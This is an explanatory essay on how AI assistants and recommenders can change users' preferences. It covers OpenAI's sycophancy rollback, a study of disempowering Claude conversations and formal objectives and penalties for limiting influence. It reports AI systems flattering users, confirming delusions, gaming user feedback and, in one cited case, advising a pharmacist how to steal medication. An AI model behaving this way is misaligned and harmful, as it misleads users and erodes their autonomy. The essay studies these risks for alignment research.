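After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement, it promised users more control over the model's personality and said that feedback would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Weighting long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people later regret, as longer horizons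 discourage clickbait, but not flattery that keeps them satisfied.

The episode is strong evidence that ordinary development can produce feedback gaming in a deployed assistant, at a far larger scale than in the experiments with Llama or with Meta's hearts. It provides no evidence about lasting changes in users, because the full release was live for only a few days and OpenAI published nothing on whether people who had used the flattering version thought or behaved differently afterwards.

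### What users think of conversations that may mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They defined three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation has potential for *reality distortion* if it could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion. It has potential for *value judgment distortion* if the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, and for *action distortion* if the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The researchers use the word "potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really valued or did next.

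The sample consisted of 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When checked, over 95 per cent of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. A human reader would therefore rate some conversations moderate that the model rated severe, and vice versa.

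| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | at least 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 0.01% to 0.076% | at least 0.5% | none found |
| Action | 0.01% to 0.076% | at least 0.9% | 0.018% |

The percentages in the third column are calculated from the numbers of conversations the researchers analysed in detail. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

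Claude distorted reality far more often by emphatically agreeing with what users already suspected than by inventing things, which was rare. Users then built on its agreement. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships as a result. Others sent messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that people had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values, partly because the researchers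 often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. Users can give a low rating for harm they notice, but those who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false.

These ratings can't show that people preferred the harmful replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies. Someone who confides in an assistant for an hour may give it a thumbs up whatever it says.

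The study also tested whether training would pass the users' apparent preference on to the assistant. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected those that scored highly on an Anthropic preference model, which rates answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed how common disempowering answers were. The preference model therefore did not discourage these answers, but it did not favour them either, whereas raw user ratings seem to. On this evidence, the danger depends on how much weight developers give to users' ratings, as it did at OpenAI.

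### Three explanations for the same clicks

Among the conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential grew during 2025, most sharply around June. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues list several other possible causes. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users have a reason to complain, so emotional conversations may make up a larger share of the rated ones without becoming more common.

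The same ambiguity affects almost any trend in a platform's records. On a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, people who like gardening click on half of the gardening posts they see, and everyone else clicks on none. Between January and June, the average number of weekly clicks on gardening posts rises from 2 per user to 4. This could happen in three ways.

| Per week | January | June: taste learned | June: taste created | June: other users lost |
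|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Users who like gardening | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Gardening posts shown | 10 to everyone | 20 to those who like them | 10 to everyone | 10 to everyone |
| Clicks on gardening posts | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Clicks per active user | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The system may have identified the people who like gardening and stopped showing gardening posts to anyone else. It may have led 400 more people to like gardening. Or 500 of the people who didn't care for gardening may have left.

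In this example, the number of active users reveals the loss of users only until new ones arrive. If 500 people join and 400 of them like gardening, the service again has 1,000 users, 800 of whom like gardening, and together they click 4,000 times. Every total is then the same as if the system had made existing users like gardening, although no individual's taste has changed.

Following individuals would settle that question but would not show why their behavior changed. Suppose 400 people who ignored gardening posts in January now click on half of them. Spring has arrived, some of them may have moved to a house with a garden, and the posts may have improved. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make the same point about AI assistants in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A person's repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both,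 and a record of the interaction leaves out the other advice and events in that person's life.

### Who has the data

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need several kinds of data, most of which only the companies have.

- The platform holds histories of the same people over many months, including those who left.
- A record of every post a person saw, whether or not they clicked on it, would reveal whether they clicked more because they saw more. The platform has this too. Outsiders can collect it from volunteers with a browser extension, as Epstein and colleagues did.
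- Reactions to posts picked at random would measure a person's taste without the recommender's choices getting in the way. YouTube already collects something close to this, since Wu and colleagues report that the system occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list. But it draws the candidate from videos that an earlier stage has already selected for that user.
- A comparison group that gets a different feed over the same months would account for the season and other outside events. Platforms can set this up for all kinds of users, and researchers can do it for volunteers.
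- Repeated surveys and choices made outside the service would help to distinguish a new preference from a new clicking habit. Independent researchers can collect these without the platform's help.
- The reward, the horizon and earlier versions of the system would help to establish whether training favoured the change. Only the company has them.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that data on how people use AI assistants is concentrated in a handful of companies. In a pilot that year, it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each design a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only summary categories and percentages. The Oxford group found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but such percentages can't establish whether Claude's warmth made users more positive or positive users drew warmer replies.

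Even within Anthropic, privacy rules restricted Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. The company also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so their study of trends had to rely on conversations that users had rated. A gradual change in what someone wants from an assistant, or from other people, would appear only in records of that person's conversations over months.

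## Which preferences should count after they have changed

Even a full record of how someone's preferences changed would not show whether the change was bad. Giving people what they want doesn't work as a standard when they want different things at different times. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who wants help eating healthily. She asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant has to go against one of these requests, and knowing exactly what Alice wanted each time doesn't settle which.

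### Earlier and later selves

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound by the promise, as if the young man who could have released her from it no longer existed. An assistant with Alice's standing order is in much the same position as the wife.

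Parfit did not think that past desires always give people reasons to act, however. He imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not the desire would last. Years later the desire has gone, and most people would say that it gives him no reason to write poems now. Parfit used this example against the idea that a rational person cares equally about every part of their life. If past desires don't count, it is hard to explain why future ones should. On the rival view, which he called the present-aim theory, people have reason to do what serves their present aims.

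The obvious objection is that this leaves the future self unprotected. A twenty-year-old who doesn't care about their lungs at sixty would have no reason to stop smoking. Parfit answered that great imprudence may be morally wrong, much like harming someone else. His answer is stronger for the makers of an assistant, because they would actually be harming someone else.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should choose the option with the highest weighted average utility across their past, present and future selves, $\sum_i w_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the option's utility for self $i$ and $w_i$ is that self's weight. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but point out that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans. Suppose the self who is deciding gets a weight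 of 0.7 and the other self gets 0.3. Today's Alice rates a healthy diet 10 and fast food 0, and next month's Alice does the reverse. The diet wins by 7 to 3 today, but fast food wins by the same margin next month, so the assistant starts a diet and then abandons it.

Fixing the weights permanently would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose them. The average also makes sense only if the selves use the same rating scale. Otherwise, a system could gain by producing a self who rates everything more generously.

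### Preferences that fit the circumstances

Other philosophers ask where a preference came from. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if people form it, without noticing, because the alternatives are out of reach. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to enjoy what one can have, and with learning from experience. A person who has tried both town and country life and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a flat in town becomes available, whereas the fox might change his mind if he could reach the grapes.

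Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a similar argument about poverty. People in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measures of satisfaction understate what they lack. Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. He concluded that we should judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be, not only by how content they are. By that standard, the kitchen's customers would be doing badly after a month of dull food, even if they gave it high ratings.

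But adapting is often sensible. Someone who loses their sight and comes to prefer radio to cinema isn't making the fox's mistake, and Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that such preferences can be good reasons for action. An outsider who sets aside a contented person's preferences also has to replace them with some other idea of a good life, which can lead to paternalism. It seems right to examine a preference more closely when its origin is suspicious, but not to discard it automatically.

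L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty that remains even if nobody's options are restricted. Paul's examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. People learn something from such an experience that they could not have known beforehand, so they can't work out in advance how much they would value the result. The experience also changes what they care about, so they later judge the result by the values it gave them. Paul suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

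Asking other people can help someone predict whether they will be satisfied after a change, but not determine whether that satisfaction should decide the matter. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) reports that Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for someone unsure about having children to find out how similar people have liked being parents. But the parents who answer have already changed, and contented vampires would presumably recommend being a vampire.

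### Eight ways to keep score

For an engineer, the same problem is choosing whose scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in a model where the person's reward function can change over time. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score that the person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Under each objective, the system maximizes the expected value of the sum shown.

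| Objective | Formula | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment judges it | Rewards turning people into more generous judges |
| Final | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores every objection the person had before changing |
| Initial | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Changing the person doesn't change the judge | Can lock people in, or change them as a side effect |
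| Natural-shift | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)$ | Allows for changes that would have come anyway | Gives up on helping people do better than that; side effects remain |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ subject to $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Rules out influence | Rules out welcome influence too, and often everything but inaction |
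| Myopic | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | No reward for slow plans | Clickbait and flattery pay at once; the system is less capable |
| Privileged | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Works if $\theta^*$ is the right judge | Somebody has to choose $\theta^*$; side effects remain |
| Unanimous ("ParetoUD") | $EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every reachable $\theta$, with no further gain possible for one $\theta$ except at another's expense | No version of the person loses by the system's existence | Often permits only inaction |

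Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_H$ are the first and last cognitive states, $\xi^\theta$ is the full sequence of these states, and $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total utility of policy $\pi$, as judged by someone in state $\theta$.

The final objective goes wrong fastest. Under real-time scoring, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist paid only after a few steps, because his original self scored the first push at −100. Under final scoring, Bob the believer scores that push as well and gives it +100, so influence pays even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has won them over with flattery or false authority, the rater it won over gives the score. (They stress that the match depends on simplifying assumptions, and that the same training looks myopic if each reply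 counts as one step.)

### The poet

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences prevents an AI system from gaining by changing the preferences it is scored on, but it ignores how the person later feels about the result. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He would never pursue it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he comes to dislike the life and rates it at −10 points per step.

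Suppose the ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each step of encouragement and 0 to being left alone (both numbers are invented). Over ten steps, his initial preferences score a life of poetry at 100 and the alternative at 0, so the assistant encourages him throughout. If each step is scored by the preferences Derek has at the time, the first scores 10 and the other nine score −10 each, for a total of −80. Even if the unhappy Derek gave −1,000 per step, the assistant would do the same, because it counts only his initial preferences.

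So an assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences destroys them. This doesn't raise its score, which would still have been 100 if he had gone on loving poetry. In the terms of the causal diagrams, the assistant has no instrumental control incentive, but its best policy still changes him. The natural-shift objective leads to the same result because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so only his ambitious preferences are used to evaluate what happens. The myopic objective does too, because it counts only the first step, where the choice is between 10 and 0.

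It is less clear whether the assistant has wronged Derek. Carroll and colleagues count the outcome as undesirable, but Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and a friend who had stopped him for his own good might have wronged him too.

### Lock-in

Using people's initial preferences as the standard can also keep them from changing. Suppose the designers learn Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he happens to stop believing. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, adapting a term that other writers use for the possibility that advanced AI might freeze the values of whole societies. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for the same thing again.

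The paper's thought experiment based on the video game *Overcooked* shows that lock-in can happen even when the initial preferences aren't bad. A human and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the human gets up to one point of enjoyment from each item delivered, depending on taste. A player who enjoys only plates gets 1 point per soup, while one who enjoys only onions gets 3. Doing a task makes the human like it more. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until the human learns to love onions. A robot that serves a plate-lover's initial preferences instead has a reason to stop the human from ever picking up an onion, even when picking one up would help with the soup, because the human might start to enjoy it.

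### Why caution so often means doing nothing

The unanimous objective avoids both kinds of robot because it requires every self the person could become to find the system at least as good as having no system. It extends a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under this test, people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them. Paul, writing with Cass Sunstein, had earlier required only agreement afterwards, which a manipulated person might readily give.

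This test allows some influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's future selves in the two careers disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck would be worst, and so does Taylor now. The assistant may therefore argue for either career. The constrained objective would leave Taylor stuck, because taking up either career would change what Taylor wants.

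Agreement of this kind is rare. Bob's original self objects to any conspiracy content, and the tired woman in the companion example objects to her AI trainer's nudges, although she would welcome them once she had some energy. In both cases, only inaction passes. Each reachable self has a veto, including selves that only manipulation would produce, so Bob the believer could block a policy of showing him corrections. A system that is better at changing people can reach more selves, so it may face more vetoes.

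This objective rejects inaction whenever every self would do at least as well under some other policy and at least one would do better. Such a policy seldom exists, so the objective usually recommends inaction. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) slightly overstates the problem in objecting that inaction always satisfies the objective, which makes alignment trivial. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people, usually recommending inaction amounts to advising against building the product. Carroll and colleagues accept that this may sometimes be the right conclusion.

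They also doubt that a better formula exists. Bob's case and the trainer's have the same structure, and if the people involved reported the same scores, no calculation from those scores could distinguish the two cases. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge and the recommender to stop. Whatever justifies treating the two cases differently must be something the scores leave out.

### How the change came about

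One option is to judge a changed preference by the process that produced it. Ammann's essays in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argue that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones, and the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* takes the same position. Legitimacy depends on how someone came to hold a value, whatever the value is. In Ammann's example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but only Elsa's change seems objectionable. Ammann provisionally judges legitimacy by how far people direct the process themselves and could slow, stop or redirect it.

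This lets a designer ask whether users can notice, pause and undo a change, without first having to decide whether jazz is good for them. It also explains what is wrong with lock-in, which obstructs changes people might have made for themselves. But in Ammann's third case, a recommender keeps serving Finley videos about the joys of jazz until Finley is obsessed. Finley didn't seek the change and nobody forced it, and Ammann finds it neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most users of a feed are in Finley's position, so the criterion gives designers the least guidance in the cases where they most need it. It also counts against some changes people reasonably choose but can't stop halfway, such as those that follow an operation. Ammann accepts that it will sometimes rule out good changes but thinks the alternative is riskier.

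### Preferences about preferences

Which preferences count could also depend on how the person views the change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome a new taste acquired through study but resent the same taste if an advertiser planted it. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should warn users how an item is likely to change them and ask before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

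To do that, a company has to learn what people's meta-preferences are, and clicks won't reveal them. Brown lists six explanations for someone spending twelve seconds on a video, including enjoying it, hating it, and stopping because a spouse had started talking. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that industry largely abandoned stated preferences because they predicted behaviour less well, but that is a poor reason not to ask people if the aim is to learn what they wish they did. In *Digital Addiction*, 78 per cent of the phone users who could limit their own screen time set binding limits and kept them to the end, without being paid to do so. Behaviour can therefore reveal meta-preferences if people have a way to act on them.

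The harder problem is that a system can change meta-preferences too. Ashton and Franklin say so themselves, and they call the difficulty of doing it an open question. Suppose a recommender may change a preference only with the approval of the user's meta-preferences, and that obtaining this approval by influence reduces its reward by $M$ points, once. The earlier condition for influence to pay, with $K$ as the cost of the first push and $g$ and $c$ as the rewards per step from the changed and unchanged person, becomes

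$$H > \frac{K + M + g}{g - c}.$$

For Bob, with $K = g = 100$ and $c = 0$, the threshold was two steps. If $M = 500$, it rises to seven. The requirement raises the threshold, but a system with a long enough horizon still gains from influence unless it cannot change the meta-preference or the meta-preference keeps returning.

Asking people for their meta-preferences at the start, before the system can affect them, would prevent that. But this applies the initial objective to meta-preferences, so it brings back lock-in. Alice's standing order was a meta-preference, and she may have had good reasons to drop it. Brown describes a BBC journalist who realized that she was bisexual partly because Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian and bisexual characters. A recommender that showed her only what she had asked for would probably never have prompted the thought. But people can also draw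 false conclusions about themselves from recommendations that are actually based on their postcode, so Brown proposes that recommenders explain their suggestions and give users more control.

The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues summarize, offers a partial answer. Most changes affect ordinary preferences, and even when meta-preferences (preferences about what to want) also change, they can still serve as a check if the two don't change together. Researchers could test whether they do by measuring both over the same months. If users of a feed began to want more of it and also stopped minding that they wanted more, their approval would be weak evidence that the change was harmless.

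Kanwal and Tran's system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints. It must not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, make their factual beliefs less accurate, or change their preferences too far or too fast. People must be able to endorse the result on reflection, and the less certain the system is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences too, but the designer sets the tolerances, so they are closer to rules than to anything a user prefers.

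Their test of endorsement relies on the person's judgment at the end, so Bob the believer's view prevails, as it did under the final objective. The constraint on beliefs might still protect him, since conspiracy theories are mostly false. It would do less for the users of Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering AI, who became less satisfied with their friends without necessarily believing anything untrue. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints depend on moral choices, and that comparing people with how they would have developed anyway is inadequate when discrimination or addiction has already shaped what they want. This is Sen's objection, which none of the formulas in the table resolves.

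### Helping without a complete theory

People help one another every day without having settled which preferences should count. Teachers change what their pupils enjoy, and friends talk each other out of bad plans. This makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic. They compare the problem to voting, where theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property, yet societies still hold elections that most people accept.

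This answer is better than it may seem, because many cases don't need a theory. The model that Williams and colleagues trained told a pharmacist how to steal medication without anyone noticing. No reasonable standard would excuse that advice on the grounds that she wanted to steal. Standards that lead to different conclusions about Derek or Alice can lead to the same conclusion about the pharmacist, so developers can rule out such behaviour without ranking the standards. In closer cases, such as Alice's, they could copy a decent friend, who would probably remind her of what she asked for and then let her decide.

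The comparison with friends has limits, though. A friend influences a few people, who can answer back and who usually know what the friend stands to gain. A recommender may apply one rule to a billion people, and training pushes that rule towards whatever raises the score, so a standard that is only roughly right may fail in ways that a friend's rough judgment would not. Training also needs an objective, so if developers don't choose whose preferences count, the data will determine it by default.

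## Penalizing shifts away from a baseline

Developers who can't settle which preferences should count could still limit how much a system changes people's preferences. In a 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll, Stuart Russell and colleagues pick a few ways a person's preferences could change without much cause for worry, which they call *safe shifts*, and penalize a recommender for departing from them. They don't try to define a good change of preference.

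### From click records to a penalty

The method represents each item and each user's preferences as a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that user, $\hat r = u^\top x$. This value stands for engagement. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect records of the slates (short lists of items) that users saw and of what they chose. Train a network to estimate a user's current preferences from this history. A fixed formula, the *choice model*, converts the estimate into a probability of choosing each item on the next slate, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the real choices.
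2. Simulate the new policy before any real user meets it. Estimate the user's preferences, let the policy pick a slate, draw a choice from the predicted probabilities, add both to the history, and repeat.
3. Work backwards from each user's later choices to estimate the preferences they started with.
4. From that starting point, estimate how the preferences would have developed if every slate had been random.
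5. Train the policy on the simulated users to maximize

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(u_t) + w_1\,\hat r(u_0) + w_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big].$$

All three terms measure the value of the items the user picks under policy $\pi$. The first uses the user's preferences at step $t$, so it measures ordinary engagement. The second uses the user's initial preferences $u_0$. The third uses the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would have had at step $t$ after random recommendations. The designer chooses the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.

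The formula contains no minus sign, but it comes from one that does. Carroll and colleagues start with engagement and subtract a penalty for each baseline, equal to a weight times the difference between what the items are worth to the actual user and what they would be worth to the baseline user. If each penalty has a weight of one third, this is

$$\hat r(u) - \tfrac13\big[\hat r(u) - \hat r(u_0)\big] - \tfrac13\big[\hat r(u) - \hat r(u^{\text{rnd}})\big] = \tfrac13\big[\hat r(u) + \hat r(u_0) + \hat r(u^{\text{rnd}})\big],$$

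so all three terms count equally, as they did in the experiments.

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, pushing such content on him for $H$ steps scored $100(H-2)$ by his preferences of the moment. His initial self scores every push at −100, and so does the Bob who would have existed without the pushes, if we assume that the baseline leaves him alone. With equal weights on all three scores, the total is $100(H-2) - 200H$, which is negative at every horizon. If the two added scores have weights of only 0.4 each, the total is $20H - 200$, and the system gains from converting Bob once the horizon exceeds ten steps. A weak penalty therefore only increases the horizon needed for the system to gain from influencing him.

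The formula adds up the scores from three of the eight objectives (real-time, initial and natural-shift), so it keeps some of their faults. Derek's assistant would still turn him into an unhappy poet. With the invented scores, doing so earns 100 over ten steps by his initial preferences, 100 by the preferences he would have kept without the assistant, and −80 by those he actually has. The total is 120, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. But his later unhappiness does lower the total, and if he rated a poet's life below about −23 per step, the assistant would leave him alone.

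### The simulated trial

Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check their estimates, so they tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are both represented as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it matches their preference exactly, 0 if it is at right angles to it, and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. Users' preferences start at around 130 degrees.

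The researchers built two attractors into the circle, a weak one at 80 degrees and a strong one at 270. Users whose preferences lie there choose less randomly, so they pick items that match their preferences better, and engagement rises. Like Elster's fox, who adjusted his tastes to what he could get, users also drift towards preferences that the feed they expect would satisfy. They expect the next feed to look like the last one, so a recommender can lead them around the circle by what it shows.

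The learned user model came from 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. However, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users for the results below, so errors in the learned model did not affect those results.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
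| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender trained over a long horizon drove users' preferences towards the strong attractor at 270 degrees, whereas random recommendations let them drift towards the weak one at 80 degrees. The items it recommended suited users' new preferences but had slightly negative value under their original ones. The myopic recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree.

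With the penalty, long-horizon training kept preferences much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent. By comparison, YouTube's engineers thought improvements of less than 1 per cent were worth reporting. A company that now uses a myopic recommender would lose less engagement by switching to penalized long-horizon training, about 8 per cent in this simulation.

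The sum in the last column is weak evidence for the method, because the penalized systems were trained to maximize it. Their high sums show mainly that the training worked. The paper's plots of where users' preferences ended up are better evidence, because the formula scores items and doesn't measure preferences directly.

The last row also contains an oddity that the paper does not discuss. The penalized system's items were worth 6.21 by users' initial preferences and only 5.28 by their current ones, so it was serving tastes that users had partly lost. The "distance" from the initial preferences is then $5.28 - 6.21 = -0.93$, and subtracting this negative penalty gives the system a bonus. A measure that couldn't fall below zero would avoid this, and Carroll and colleagues note that designers can easily use a different measure.

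### When the user model is wrong

A real company would have to rely on the learned model both to train and to evaluate the recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two more long-horizon recommenders entirely inside the learned model, then compared the model-based evaluation of each with its true results.

| Recommender trained in the learned model | True sum | Estimated sum | True value by random-feed preferences | Estimated value |
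|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| With penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The model's estimate was nearly right for the penalized recommender but more than twice the true score for the unpenalized one. The model also overestimated the score of the unpenalized recommender trained directly on the simulated users, though by less, giving 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. Most of the error in the table comes from the random-feed term, for which the model got even the sign wrong. The model probably did worst here because the unpenalized policy took users to parts of the circle that few of the histories covered.

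The model ranked the recommenders correctly, and the penalty worked well even though the recommender had learned it from an imperfect model. But the model estimated the difference between the two sums at 8 points, when the true difference is about 12. An error of this size could reverse the order of two policies that differed by less, and it would favour the more manipulative one.

The conditions also favored the model. In half of the histories, users saw an even mix of all content four times out of five, which was the study's version of a random feed. A commercial platform's records mostly cover what people did when an engagement-maximizing system chose their content.

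### An influence budget

A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty on influence. Suppose Bob the believer scores each push at +500 instead of +100. After the two baseline terms subtract 200, every later push still adds 300 points, so the system converts him.

Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit instead. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy. The gap between them is

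$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance between the expected preferences. The system may use a policy only if

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

The *influence budget* $B$ limits the total over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one step.

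Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that shows more and more short, fast videos until people lose patience with long ones. Suppose that without it a person would pick a short video from a balanced menu 40 per cent of the time. Set the budget at 50 percentage points over five weeks and the weekly limit at 15. (The numbers are invented.)

| Effect of the recommender | Gap in weeks 1 to 5 | Total | Within budget? | Within weekly limit? |
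|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady build-up | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 75 | no | no |
| Brief craze | 0, 30, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | yes | no |
| Lasting shift of 12 points | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 | no | yes |
| Lasting shift of 10 points | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | yes | yes |

A lasting shift counts against the budget every week. The 10-point shift stays within the budget over five weeks, but over fifty weeks the same budget would allow a lasting shift of only 1 point. The designer therefore has to decide whether the budget grows with time. If it stays fixed, it allows almost no lasting change over a long enough period.

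Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step limit to control the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. A recommender could open the full 15-point gap in the first week without breaking the rule. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap changes from one week to the next.

Averages can also hide influence. If a company places its users on a single political scale and computes the gap from their average position, a recommender could move half of them 30 points left and half 30 points right, and the gap would be zero. To detect these shifts, the company would have to calculate the gap for each person or compare the whole distribution of opinions.

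A budget does not penalize influence below the limit, so a recommender trained on engagement would use the whole budget on whichever change raises engagement most. One could combine the two approaches by penalizing all influence and also capping the total. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment, and they do not specify the distance measure, either limit or the baseline policy.

### The trouble with baselines

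Both methods depend on the baseline the designer compares people with. Researchers faced the same problem earlier in work on robots that should do a task without disturbing their surroundings. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines in small grid worlds.

In one example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while a robot walks to its goal. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the robot takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once somebody has eaten it. The robot prevents a change that it didn't cause and that nobody minds, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

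Using people's initial preferences as the baseline creates a similar incentive, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. We can use their circle to calculate its size. Suppose a user would drift by 60 degrees without any influence and always picks the best item on offer. A system that counts engagement and the initial preferences equally can score 2 points per step if it keeps the user where they were, because one item then satisfies both. If the user drifts, the system's best option is an item halfway between the initial and current preferences, which scores 1.73. Adding the random-feed term weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, assuming a random feed would let the user drift in the same way. The system then scores 2.65 if the user either stays put or drifts the full 60 degrees, and 2.73 if it stops them halfway.

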